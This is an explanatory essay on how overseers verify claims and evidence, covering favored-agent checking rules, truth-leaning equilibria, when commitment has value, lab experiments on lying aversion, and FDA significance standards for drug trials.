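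Suppose Ann and Bea are each worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 to an employer, with equal probability, and a check costs 4. If the employer believed the higher claim, both would claim 40. He can keep them honest by always checking the higher claim, but then he pays for a check even when both claims are low. It is cheaper to give Ann the job whenever Bea's claim is low. Ann then has no reason to lie. If Bea's claim is low, Ann gets the job whatever she says, and if Bea's claim is high, the employer will check any claim that could win Ann the job.

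| Rule | How often the employer checks | Average worth of the person hired, minus checking costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hire Ann without a check | Never | 25 |
| Always check the higher claim | Always | 27.25 |
| Favor Ann unless Bea claims 20 or more | 3/4 of cases | 28.25 |
| Favor Ann unless Bea claims 30 or more | 1/2 of cases | 28.6 |
| Favor Ann unless Bea claims 40 | 1/4 of cases | 27.75 |

The best threshold is the point at which the employer is indifferent between hiring Ann unchecked and making a check. If *t* is the favored agent's value and *c* the cost of checking her, Ben-Porath and colleagues define a number *t\** by

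E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *t\**}) − *c*,

where E stands for the average, and set the threshold at *t\** − *c*. For Ann, the left side is 25, which makes *t\** 23 and the threshold 19. A claim of 30 from Bea is worth 26 after the cost of the check, so it passes, while a claim of 20 is worth only 16.

The overseer should favor the candidate with the highest *t\** − *c*. Other things being equal, this is the candidate who costs the most to check, has better prospects, or has a less uncertain value. Candidates therefore have a reason to make themselves hard to check, which Ben-Porath and colleagues note can hurt the overseer. Being favored never hurts a candidate, but it may not help her much. In one of their examples, the favored agent gets the prize only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, because her rival costs very little to check and is nearly always above the threshold.

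*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) shows that a checking problem like this one can be rewritten as a problem about hard evidence. An applicant worth 10 gains most from lying. To keep her honest, the employer must ensure that a false claim wins her the job no more often than the truth would. If a claim of *t* wins with probability *p(t)*, he must therefore both check it and award the job with probability *p(t)* − *p*(10). If he raises the chances of an applicant worth 10, he can check all the others less often.

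After accounting for these savings, the employer can act as if he made no checks and the applicants had different values. Each type's value falls by 4, the cost of a check, but the lowest type's value also rises by 4 divided by her probability of 1/4, which is 16. The values 10, 20, 30 and 40 become 22, 16, 26 and 36. The new problem is a case of the Dye model in which every type except the lowest can prove her worth. Applicants originally worth 20 hide their proof and pool with those originally worth 10, while the others show theirs. The average adjusted value in the pool is (22 + 16)/2 = 19, the threshold found above.

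The employer does not need commitment in the evidence problem, but Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that such properties may not carry over to costly checking. Under the favored-agent rule everyone tells the truth, so the employer already expects a claim to be true before checking it and would rather save the 4. If applicants foresee this, they will exaggerate. This temptation to skip checks arises only when checking is costly, so an overseer who pays for checks has to commit to making them even though he expects to find nothing.

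### Penalties, faulty checks and predictable ones

A fine for lying would change these results a lot. If acceptance is worth 1 to an undeserving sender and the overseer exposes one false claim in a hundred, a fine of 99 is enough to make lying unprofitable. Real overseers can rarely punish so heavily. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a prize whose winner faces a limited penalty if his claim proves false. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist instead of picking the highest claim.

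Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, limit the penalty and also allow for checks that err. In their main example, students mark their own home exams on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. If retests are exact, the teacher should choose a cutoff γ and give γ, without a retest, to anyone who reports γ or less. She should retest a student who reports a higher grade *t* with probability

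(*t* − γ)/(*t* + ξ),

and give anyone she catches lying the lowest grade available, −ξ. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a lowest grade of 0, she retests half of those who report a 1. A student who falsely reports a 1 then gets 1 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 0.5, which she could have had without lying. If the teacher can give a grade of −1, she needs to retest only a quarter of them.

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on both accuracy and the number of retests, provided honesty is always a student's best policy and the teacher never marks an honest student down. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, they calculate that a teacher who cannot give negative grades could retest 20 per cent of students and overgrade by less than 5 per cent on average.

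Faulty checks are much harder to accommodate. An honest student who usually scores 0.8 may score 0.7 on the day, and a teacher who punishes every mismatch would punish her too. Meir and colleagues therefore make the grade depend on the retest score *s* by degrees. In their simplest rule, the teacher retests a student who reports *r* with probability *r*. The grade is *r* + 1/4 without a retest and 2*s* − 3/4 with one. A student whose average score is *t* can then expect

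1/4 + 2*rt* − *r*²,

which is highest when *r* = *t*, so honesty is her best policy even though the teacher can never be sure that anyone lied. She also cannot gain by failing the retest on purpose, because a lower score always means a lower grade.

The result is less accurate grading and more retesting. If all levels of competence are equally common, the teacher retests half the class and still overgrades by 1/12 on average, and her scale has to extend down to −3/4. Meir and colleagues conjecture that, without negative grades, no rule that keeps students honest beats a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks. On the SAT scores, exact retests without negative grades did better than faulty retests with heavy penalties. Meir and colleagues also describe a 2025 paper by Ball and Kattwinkel in which the checks are again fallible but free, and the overseer must choose the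 best test for each report.

All the random rules depend on the sender being unable to predict which check the overseer will make. If the lawyer can predict which witness the judge will check, she tells the truth about that witness and misreports the other, and the judge is wrong as often as if he released everyone. In the example with three aspects, a sender who can predict the coin flip raises the overseer's error from 3/16 to 3/8, which is worse than the 1/4 he could get with an openly predictable rule. The random check is better only if undeserving senders guess the coin flip correctly less than two-thirds of the time.

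## A dean sets a professor's salary: when commitment adds nothing

An overseer who can only accept or refuse must judge evidence as either good enough or not, but one who sets an amount, such as a salary or a price, can give a little less when the evidence is weaker. Hart and colleagues study decisions about amounts, using the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor exactly what she is worth to the university, while she wants as much as she can get. He asks her for evidence, such as whether a journal has accepted her latest paper.

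Half of all professors have no evidence, and they are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. A professor with bad evidence, such as a rejection letter, can hide it and pass for one with no evidence.

Under discretion, a professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90. One with bad evidence would get 30 if she showed it, so she stays silent. The dean knows that a third of silent professors are hiding bad evidence, so he pays each silent professor 50, the average of two worth 60 and one worth 30. This is the only equilibrium in which he responds sensibly to whatever a professor shows him.

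Now suppose the dean can announce a pay scale and bind himself to it. He wants to minimize the average squared difference between pay and worth. Under discretion, he pays professors with good evidence what they are worth, underpays those without evidence by 10 and overpays those with bad evidence by 20. His average squared error is 0.5 × 10² + 0.25 × 20² = 150.

To do better, the dean would have to pay less for bad evidence than for silence, ideally 30 and 60. But a professor with bad evidence can always stay silent, so she will show it only if it pays at least as much as silence. Any scale that gets professors to show bad evidence must therefore pay those worth 30 at least as much as those worth 60. If it pays them more, the dean can reduce his error by cutting the pay for bad evidence or raising the pay for silence until the two are equal. The best single amount for both groups is 50, which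 is what he paid under discretion.

| Pay for good evidence | Pay for silence | Pay for bad evidence | What professors with bad evidence do | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 30 | Hide it | 225 |
| 90 | 50 | 30 | Hide it | 150 |
| 90 | 45 | 55 | Show it | 269 |
| 90 | 30 | 30 | Either | 450 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | Either | 450 |

Paying only 30 for silence removes the reward for hiding bad evidence, but it underpays half of all professors by 30. The dean can separate good evidence from silence because professors with more to show are also worth more. If they were worth less, no pay scale could usefully separate them from the rest, because they could always pretend to have nothing.

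### When the dean ignores evidence

The dean has no reason to ignore good evidence in this example, since only a professor worth 90 can produce it, but he does have one in Hart and colleagues' second example. A fifth of all professors now have only an acceptance letter and are worth 102. A twentieth have both an acceptance and a rejection letter and are worth 42, and they can show both letters, either one, or neither. The other professors are the same as before.

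Professors who can show an acceptance are still worth 90 on average, so one equilibrium looks much like the old one. The dean pays 90 for an acceptance and 50 for silence, and professors with both letters show only the acceptance.

But there is now another equilibrium, in which nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60, the average for all professors. It holds only if he would pay no more than 60 for an unexpected acceptance letter. To justify that, he must think it at least 70 per cent likely that the professor is hiding a rejection. This is an odd belief, since professors with only an acceptance are four times as common as those with both letters. But no letter ever arrives, so he never finds out that he is wrong. The dean's average squared error is 594 in this equilibrium, compared with 294 in the one where evidence counts.

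Hart and colleagues exclude such equilibria with a two-part assumption they call *truth-leaning*. A sender who would get the same reward for the whole truth as for part of it tells the whole truth. There is also always a tiny chance that a sender reveals everything, for example because she attaches a document by mistake. Formally, they add a small bonus for telling the whole truth and a small minimum probability of telling it, find the equilibria of the altered game, and let the bonus and the probability shrink to zero.

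As a result, the dean takes unexpected evidence at face value. If nobody is supposed to show an acceptance letter and one arrives by accident, he concludes that the professor who sent it has no other letter, and pays 102. Every professor with an acceptance would then want to show it, so staying silent is no longer an equilibrium. Once the professors with both letters also show their acceptances, the salary for showing one settles at 90.

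In a truth-leaning equilibrium, nobody pretends to be a type that is worth less. Senders who reveal everything get at most what they are worth, while those who hide something get more than they are worth. This is because weaker types imitate the honest ones, and the dean lowers the pay for everyone who shows the same evidence. In the second example, a professor with only an acceptance is worth 102 but gets 90, and one who hides a rejection behind her acceptance is worth 42 but also gets 90.

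### The theorem and its conditions

Hart and colleagues prove that all truth-leaning equilibria give the same rewards as the best binding rule. Their result is stronger than Glazer and Rubinstein's for yes-or-no decisions, where the overseer may still need to announce the best rule. In Hart and colleagues' model, senders' slight preference for the truth is enough to select the right equilibrium without an announcement.

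The theorem has three main conditions:

- Every type wants the reward to be as high as possible and cares about nothing else, apart from the slight preference for the truth.
- The overseer's payoff is *single-peaked*. Whatever it believes about the sender, there is one best reward, and its expected payoff falls steadily as the reward moves away from that point in either direction.
- Every type can show all the evidence it has. Also, if one type can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, then the first can imitate the third.

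Squared error satisfies the condition on payoffs, but so do many other measures, including some that treat overpaying as worse than underpaying. Under the theorem, a type with a lot of evidence may be worth more or less than one with little, but the evidence must exist before the overseer announces the rule. Hart and colleagues show by counterexample that the result can fail if any of these conditions is dropped. The sender with five facts who can show only two does not meet the condition on evidence, because a type with three favorable facts cannot show the whole truth.

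The proof extends the argument about the dean. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, each group of senders who give the same message contains one type telling the whole truth and perhaps others imitating it. With squared error, everyone in the group gets the group's average worth. Each imitator is worth less than that average, since otherwise it would do at least as well by telling the whole truth.

Any announced scale must pay the imitators at least as much as the type they imitate, because they can always go on imitating it. Suppose a scale pays some imitators more. Those imitators are each worth less than the group's average, so the members who still get the lowest amount are worth at least that much on average. The best amount to pay those members is therefore no lower than the group's average, which makes the better-paid imitators even more overpaid than before. So the overseer does best to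 pay the whole group its average, as it already does in equilibrium. The same argument applies to every group.

With squared error, the professors' average pay is also the same in every equilibrium, because the dean always pays each group what it is worth on average. Better evidence only changes how the money is divided among the professors. Their average pay is 60 in both examples.

Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to financial markets, where managers may legally withhold some news about their firms. The equilibria that earlier researchers studied in these markets have the same outcomes as truth-leaning equilibria. So under the theorem's conditions, investors could not separate good firms from bad ones any better by committing to a pricing rule. Hart and colleagues also draw conclusions about a defendant's right to silence.

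The theorem does not cover yes-or-no decisions, because the overseer cannot adjust the reward by degrees. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist in this case. In the paper's example, a new aircraft design is good or bad with equal probability, and the manufacturer of a bad design has evidence of its faults with probability 2/3. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it should approve only if the design is good with probability at least 2/3.

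If manufacturers show all their bad evidence, silence means the design is good with probability 3/4, and the regulator approves it. Manufacturers with bad evidence will therefore hide it. But if they all hide it, silence means the design is good with probability only 1/2, so the regulator rejects every design. A manufacturer with bad evidence is then rejected whether or not it shows the evidence, so truth-leaning requires it to show it, and the probability that a design is good after silence returns to 3/4.

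The game still has ordinary equilibria. In all of them, the regulator rejects every design and manufacturers hide bad evidence at least a quarter of the time. Commitment doesn't help, because the best binding rule also rejects every design. Truth-leaning doesn't pick out an equilibrium here. Jiang instead assumes that the manufacturer is slightly unsure how strict the regulator is. Silence then always has some chance of success, so the manufacturer hides its bad evidence every time.

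### What a group of senders could announce

Truth-leaning relies on a small preference for honesty. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) offer a justification based only on self-interest. They reject an equilibrium if a group of types could announce a different plan and every member would gain once the overseer correctly worked out who would join.

In one equilibrium, the dean ignores evidence and pays everyone 60. Professors with an acceptance letter could announce that they will all show it. Only they can do so, and they are worth 90 on average, so a dean who understood the announcement would pay them 90. All of them would gain, including those who also have a rejection, so the equilibrium fails the test. Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning outcome in Hart and colleagues' setting passes it. A dean can therefore expect the good equilibrium even if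 professors have no preference for honesty, provided they can coordinate in this way.

Outside that setting, the same test can favor the sender. In another of their examples, a centrist politician seeking re-election knows whether conditions call for a left-wing or a right-wing policy. The two cases are equally likely, and she can prove which one holds or say nothing. A voter gets 1 from electing the challenger who suits the conditions, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from re-electing her.

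In one equilibrium the incumbent says nothing and keeps her job, which gives the voter 0.9. In others, the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one side, so the incumbent loses whatever she does. In the best of these for the voter, he always learns the truth and gets 1, the most any binding rule could give him. But both types of incumbent would gain by announcing that they will stay silent and that their silence means nothing. Only the equilibrium in which the voter gets 0.9 passes the test. So even when the best equilibrium matches the best binding rule, there can be good reasons to doubt that the overseer will get that outcome.

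### A thousand types scored in two ways

Whether commitment helps depends on the overseer's payoff as well as the evidence. Lipman shows this with the example from the first section, in which types 1 to 999 can prove their number but type 1,000, the likeliest, cannot. When only an exact match counted, the overseer could raise its chance of being right from 2/1001 to 999/1001 by committing to answer silence with 0.

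Suppose instead that the overseer wants to minimize its squared error. Answering silence with 0 still makes every other type show its proof, but the overseer is off by 1,000 whenever the sender is type 1,000. If it answers silence with 1, it is slightly closer to the truth about type 1,000 and still right about type 1, who gets a 1 with or without proof. Types 1 and 1,000 now get the same answer, and because type 1,000 is twice as likely as type 1, their average is 667. The overseer therefore reduces its squared error further by raising its answer to 2.

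Each increase gives another low type a reason to hide its proof, and the overseer overestimates these types a little. The increases are worthwhile until the answer equals the average of everyone who gets it. That happens when types 1 to 61 have joined type 1,000. Their average is

(1 + 2 + … + 61 + 2 × 1,000) / 63 = 3,891 / 63 ≈ 61.76.

Type 62 does better by showing its proof, so the process stops. This is the equilibrium under discretion, where the overseer responds to silence with the average of the types that stay silent. If the overseer had committed to answering silence with 0, its average squared error would have been about 1,998, compared with about 1,835 in equilibrium.

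The threat to answer silence with 0 works equally well under both scoring rules. When only an exact match counts, an overseer who is going to be wrong about type 1,000 does no worse by being off by 1,000 than by 1. With squared error, carrying out the threat against the one type that could not have shown any proof greatly lowers the overseer's payoff. An exact-match payoff is not single-peaked, because it does not rise as the answer gets closer to the truth.

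### A general theorem

Suppose the sender has several equally good ways to respond to the best binding rule. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if the overseer is also indifferent between them, commitment has no value. This result covers both salary-setting and yes-or-no decisions. Its simplest version assumes that each side has finitely many strategies.

Lipman explains the proof as follows. Let *g* be the best binding rule and *V* the overseer's payoff from it. Consider a game in which the overseer may use any rule, but the sender may choose only among its best responses to *g*. This game has an equilibrium, in which the sender uses some strategy *b* and the overseer some rule *h*.

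If *g* is as good as *h* against *b*, then *g* and *b* form an equilibrium of the original game, and the overseer gets *V* without commitment. Suppose instead that *h* is strictly better than *g* against *b*. The overseer could then announce that it will follow *g* almost always and *h* with a tiny probability. The sender would still choose among its best responses to *g*, and would use *h* only to break ties. Since *b* breaks those ties in the best way for the sender, the sender is willing to use it. The overseer then gets slightly more than *V*, which is impossible because *V* was the most that any binding rule could give.

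In a yes-or-no decision, all of a sender's best responses give it the same chance of acceptance, so the overseer doesn't care which one it uses. The same is true when the best rule involves no lotteries and each type always wants a higher reward or always wants a lower one, because every best response then leads to the same reward. The theorem doesn't cover the employer with a senior and a junior post, because his best rule leaves junior applicants indifferent about showing a document that he very much wants to see.

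The exact-match overseer falls outside it for a similar reason. If senders care about the average answer, the overseer can do slightly better than always answering silence with 0. It can sometimes answer 1,000 instead, just often enough that the lowest types are indifferent between showing their proof and hiding it. The overseer would do worse if they hid it.

Competition between senders need not change the result. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's 2019 paper includes the case of a dean who has one new post to give to a department, when each department has evidence only about itself. Each department behaves as if the dean were simply estimating its worth. He gives the post to the one with the highest estimate, and no binding rule does better. In the Dye model, this amounts to a favored-agent rule like the one for costly checks. The favorite is the department the dean would rate highest if none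 presented evidence.

Hancart shows that commitment can have no value even when the overseer is not indifferent between all the sender's best responses. If the sender has finitely many strategies, it is enough that a small change in the announced rule cannot cause a sudden change in the overseer's payoff. In one example, an employee can secretly train before her employer decides how much to invest in each of two products. If he invests in the one she likes, she doesn't mind whether she trains, but he would much prefer that she did, so the theorem of Ben-Porath and colleagues does not apply. Commitment still has no value, because his payoff changes smoothly with the rule.

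### Senders who want different things

Commitment can regain its value when types have different preferences, and Hart and colleagues mention a variant of the dean's problem in which it does. This can also happen in the first example if professors with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties they could not fulfill. Under discretion, the dean pays silent professors between 50 and 60, depending on how many of those with bad evidence hide it, and pays 30 to those who show it. Professors with bad evidence therefore hide it, and the dean's average squared error is 150 as before.

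If the dean commits to paying 41 for bad evidence and 60 for silence, these professors will show their evidence, because 41 is closer to 50 than 60 is. His error falls to 0.25 × 11², or about 30. He could not do this without commitment, because once he saw the bad evidence he would want to pay 30. The original argument fails because he can now pay less for bad evidence than for silence and professors will still show it.

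Types can also differ in a way that is harder to notice. Hancart gives an abstract example in which all types rank the possible outcomes in the same order but differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose that the dean can award a small, medium or large grant. Of all professors, 60 per cent have a document that they can show or hide, and the rest have nothing to show. One version of Hancart's example has these payoffs:

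| | Small grant | Medium grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor without the document | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dean, if she has no document | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Professor with the document | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dean, if she has the document | 1 | −0.25 | −1 |

Under discretion, the dean gives a small grant to anyone who shows the document, so nobody shows it if they might get more by staying silent. The best he can do is give everyone a medium grant, which gives him an average payoff of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.45.

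Suppose the dean instead commits to giving a medium grant to a professor who shows the document and holding a lottery for one who doesn't, with a 3/4 chance of a large grant and a 1/4 chance of a small one. A professor with the document expects a payoff of 0.75 whether or not she shows it, so she is willing to show it. A professor without it expects 2.5 from the lottery, more than the 2 she would get from a medium grant. The dean's average payoff rises to 0.4 × 4.25 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.55.

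This gain is fragile. If the dean makes the lottery even slightly more attractive, every professor with the document will hide it, and the dean's payoff will drop suddenly. Hancart's condition excludes such jumps.

### What people do in the laboratory

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested with human subjects whether commitment and discretion are equivalent in a simple evidence game. As in the dean's problem, the sender wanted the highest reward, and the receiver wanted the reward to match the sender's true value. The outcomes differed with and without commitment, and commitment had value, although in theory the receiver should have done equally well either way.

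According to a summary from the consulting firm Bates White, receivers who could commit judged senders more accurately, and senders also earned more overall. Osun and Ozbay attribute the results to an aversion to lying. Some people will show unfavorable evidence even when hiding it would pay more, and a receiver who can commit can design the pay scale to take advantage of this.

For example, suppose a professor with bad evidence would give up as much as 15 in salary to avoid hiding it. Without commitment she still hides it, because showing it pays 30 and silence pays at least 50. But if the dean commits to paying 40 for bad evidence and 55 for silence, the difference is only 15, so she is willing to show it. He overpays her by 10 and underpays professors without evidence by 5, but his average squared error falls from 150 to 37.5. He has to commit because after seeing the bad evidence he would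 rather pay 30, and if she expected that, she would hide it.

Truth-leaning is also a preference for honesty, but it is so weak that it only breaks ties. A stronger preference can make commitment worthwhile, though a very strong one makes it unnecessary again. A professor who would give up more than 30 to avoid hiding her evidence will show it under discretion, even if she would earn 60 by staying silent. The example doesn't explain all of the experiment's results, because the professors' average pay stays at 60, whereas Osun and Ozbay's senders earned more under commitment.

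Other experimental evidence suggests that aversion to lying matters. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) studied a setting in which a worker reports her type to a principal. One equilibrium produces the outcome the principal wants, and another is better for the worker. They varied whether a false report was an explicit lie or only an implicit one. More workers told the truth, and the principal earned more, when the lie was explicit.

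These workers made claims rather than choosing which evidence to show, so the result may not carry over directly. If it does, an overseer could benefit from requiring senders to sign a statement that they have shown everything relevant, because signing a false statement would probably feel like lying, while leaving out a bad result may not.

In other respects, people in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in which senders choose which evidence to show from a larger pool, and confirmed its main qualitative predictions. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) found that senders disclosed fully when their interests matched the receiver's and were vague otherwise. Receivers took the evidence into account, but a model of strategic thinking that doesn't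 assume equilibrium could explain most of the behavior.

The theorems also assume that the overseer is suitably suspicious of what it doesn't see, but real overseers may be too trusting. In an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2017), buyers did not adjust their bids for the sellers' selective disclosure. A dean who made this mistake would infer nothing from a professor's silence and pay 60, raising his average squared error from 150 to 225. He would gain from a fixed rule to pay 50 for silence, even though the rule has no value to a dean who reasons correctly. But someone would have to work out the 50 for him in advance, and he might eventually learn to pay that amount from experience. In an earlier auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues (1989), buyers came to assume the worst about what sellers left out, but only after repeated rounds.

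## Drug approval: a rule that decides who gathers evidence

A drug company usually has to create its evidence, unlike the dean's professors, who already had their letters when he announced his pay scale. The company decides whether to run a trial after learning what result the regulator will accept, so the acceptance rule affects which drugs companies test as well as which ones the regulator approves.

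### The American standard

In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and that it works. Congress added the requirement to show effectiveness in 1962. The law requires "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA explained in its draft guidance to companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019), that it had generally read this as requiring at least two trials, "each convincing on its own". A second trial makes it less likely that chance or bias produced the result.

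Statisticians measure the role of chance with a *p-value*, the probability that a drug with no effect would do at least as well as the tested drug did. The regulator sets a *significance level* and counts the trial as a success if the p-value is at or below it. The usual level is 0.05 if luck in either direction counts, or 0.025 if only luck in the drug's favor counts (a one-sided test). The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the FDA uses the one-sided 0.025 level in its latest draft, accepts weaker results in some circumstances, and warns that 0.025 may be too lax in others. At the 0.025 level, a drug with no effect passes one trial 1 time in 40, and two trials 1 time in 1,600.

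The two-trial requirement has been loosening for decades. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as strong evidence of how the drug acts on the disease. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017, one has been the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval. In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the default. In BioSpace's article *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said that companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough, and now the FDA would have to explain why it wanted a second.

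Both men had left the agency by the end of May. In June the FDA published a revised draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which explains how companies can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence. If the confirmatory evidence comes only from early-phase studies, the trial itself must be "highly persuasive". However, the draft does not make one trial the default, as Mondaq's legal analysis *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) points out. The FDA's website still listed the guidance as a draft in August, with comments open until September 22.

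The FDA is only loosely committed to any of this. Its guidance binds neither the agency nor the companies. A company can discuss its plans with the FDA before its final trials, but the decision still depends on the agency's review of the results. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine because of the comparison vaccine used in the trial. Moderna's chief executive told European Pharmaceutical Review (*FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*) that the FDA had agreed to the study before it began. The agency reversed its refusal a week later.

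### What a significance level deters

Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, treats the significance level as a way to keep companies with useless drugs from applying. Suppose that a company knows its drug is useless. A trial costs *C*, approval is worth *B*, and the regulator approves any drug that passes a test at significance level α. The company passes by luck with probability α, so its expected profit from running the trial is α*B* − *C*. It stays out if

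α*B* < *C*, or equivalently α < *C*/*B*.

For example, if a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company with a useless drug expects to make 0.05 × $1,000 million − $10 million = $40 million under a 5 per cent test, so it has a reason to run the trial. Under a 1 per cent test it breaks even on average, and under a 0.5 per cent test it loses $5 million on average. A company whose drug works and has a 75 per cent chance of passing the 0.5 per cent test still expects to make $740 million, so it goes ahead.

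The regulator can set this level without knowing anything about the drug except the cost of the trial and the value of approval. Tetenov estimates that *C*/*B* is about 15 per cent for an average late-stage drug trial, which would make the usual test much stricter than deterrence requires. But the ratio varies greatly between drugs, so a single level will be too lax for some and too strict for others.

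The condition also deters only companies that are nearly sure their drug is useless. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 1 per cent chance of working. Under the 0.5 per cent test, the drug passes with probability 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01245, so the trial has an expected payoff of $12.45 million, which is more than it costs. If many companies test drugs this unlikely to work, about 40 per cent of those that pass will be useless. The regulator would have to make the test even stricter to keep these companies out.

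Requiring a second trial makes it much harder to profit from testing a useless drug. Makary and Prasad put the cost of one late-stage trial at $30 million to $150 million. With a single trial at the 0.025 level, testing a useless drug becomes profitable once approval is worth more than 40 times the cost of the trial, or $1.2 billion for a $30 million trial. With two trials, a company would run the second only if the first succeeded, so it would run 1.025 trials on average for a useless drug, which would pass both 1 time in 1,600. To make testing profitable, approval would then have to be worth more than 1,640 times the cost of a trial, or about $49 billion.

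A single trial with a much stricter significance level would protect against luck just as well as two trials, though not against a bias built into that trial. Confirmatory evidence also helps, and how much depends on how hard it would be to find such evidence for a useless drug. Makary and Prasad argued that a second trial gives false assurance if both have the same flaws, such as a poor comparison treatment. That is true of design flaws, but a second trial still protects against luck.

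### Letting the company choose its own bet

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan, Sklar and colleagues, 2022), the regulator offers a menu of contracts. The company picks a contract before seeing any data, pays for the trial, and receives a reward that depends on the result. The regulator wants no contract on the menu to be profitable for a company with a useless drug.

The solution uses an *e-value*, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the drug works, where the bet makes no profit on average if the drug is useless. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the drug works. If the drug is useless, the chance of an e-value of 100 or more is at most 1 in 100, since otherwise the average would be above 1.

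An ordinary test is a special case. A 1 per cent test pays 100 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails, which averages 1 for a useless drug. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu deters every company with a useless drug exactly when no contract pays more than the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. With a $10 million trial, the regulator could therefore offer all of these:

| Contract | Average reward for a useless drug |
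|---|---|
| $1 billion if the drug passes a 1% test | $10 million |
| $200 million if the drug passes a 5% test | $10 million |
| $500 million for passing a 1% test on survival, and $500 million for passing a 1% test on pain | $10 million |

None of them is profitable for a company with a useless drug, but other companies can choose the one that suits what they know. Suppose a small company's drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing the 5 per cent test and a 57 per cent chance of passing the 1 per cent test. The larger prize for passing the 1 per cent test is worth more on average, but a company that could not survive a failed trial might prefer the smaller prize for the easier test. A company that expects its drug to relieve pain without prolonging life would put its whole bet on pain relief.

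The rewards are hard to pay. The FDA normally either approves a drug or refuses it, and the value of approval then depends on the market. To offer a $200 million prize, a regulator would need something like a license limited to a certain number of patients or years.

### When the company also chooses the size of its trial

Companies also decide how many patients to test. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, add this decision to the model. The company knows the probability μ₀ that its drug helps a patient, and the regulator wants to approve the drug only if μ₀ is at least μ_b, the success rate of existing treatments. The regulator announces a significance level α. The company then stays out or tests *n* patients, which gives it an expected profit of

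*R* · Pass(α, μ₀, *n*) − (*c₀* + *cn*),

where *R* is the revenue from approval, Pass is the probability of passing, *c₀* is a fixed cost and *c* is the cost per patient.

Hossain and colleagues prove that, for any α, companies whose drugs are better than some cutoff run a trial and the rest stay out. If the regulator relaxes the test, the cutoff falls. The *critical p-value*, written α̂, is the significance level at which the cutoff equals μ_b, so that companies run trials for exactly the drugs that are better than the existing treatments.

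The regulator should never set a level stricter than α̂. No bad drugs enter below α̂ anyway, so a stricter test only loses good ones. Relaxing the test above α̂ approves more good drugs but also lets in more bad ones, so the best level depends on how harmful each error is. If false acceptances are much worse than false rejections, the best level may be close to α̂.

This is a version of Tetenov's condition. A drug that is only as good as existing treatments passes with probability α no matter how many patients the company tests, so the company would run the smallest trial allowed. The company breaks even when α equals the cost of that trial, including the fixed cost, divided by *R*.

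A regulator that looks only at the drugs companies submit could easily misjudge the effect of its rule, because it doesn't see the drugs that companies never tested. When it relaxes a strict test, companies whose drugs are only slightly better than existing ones start running trials. These drugs often fail, so the failure rate among good drugs in trials can rise even as the regulator approves more good drugs overall.

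Hossain and colleagues estimate α̂ from public figures on costs and revenues for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. They find that 0.05 is about right for a drug with typical revenue in each group. But for a cancer drug that earns around $5 billion over its lifetime, α̂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the usual test would keep out good drugs without keeping out any more bad ones.

These estimates depend heavily on which costs are counted when a company decides whether to run a final trial. The median fixed cost they use for cancer drugs, about $650 million, includes research and development, but the company has already spent much of that by then. If only the $30 million to $150 million for the trial remains, and approval is worth $13 billion, the critical level is between about 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. On those figures a 5 per cent test is far too lax. In reply to a related worry, Hossain and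 colleagues say that a useless drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because doctors and later studies would expose it. That makes approval of a useless drug worth less to the company, though how much less depends on how quickly doctors and researchers discover that it doesn't work.

### Why the regulator would want to break its rule

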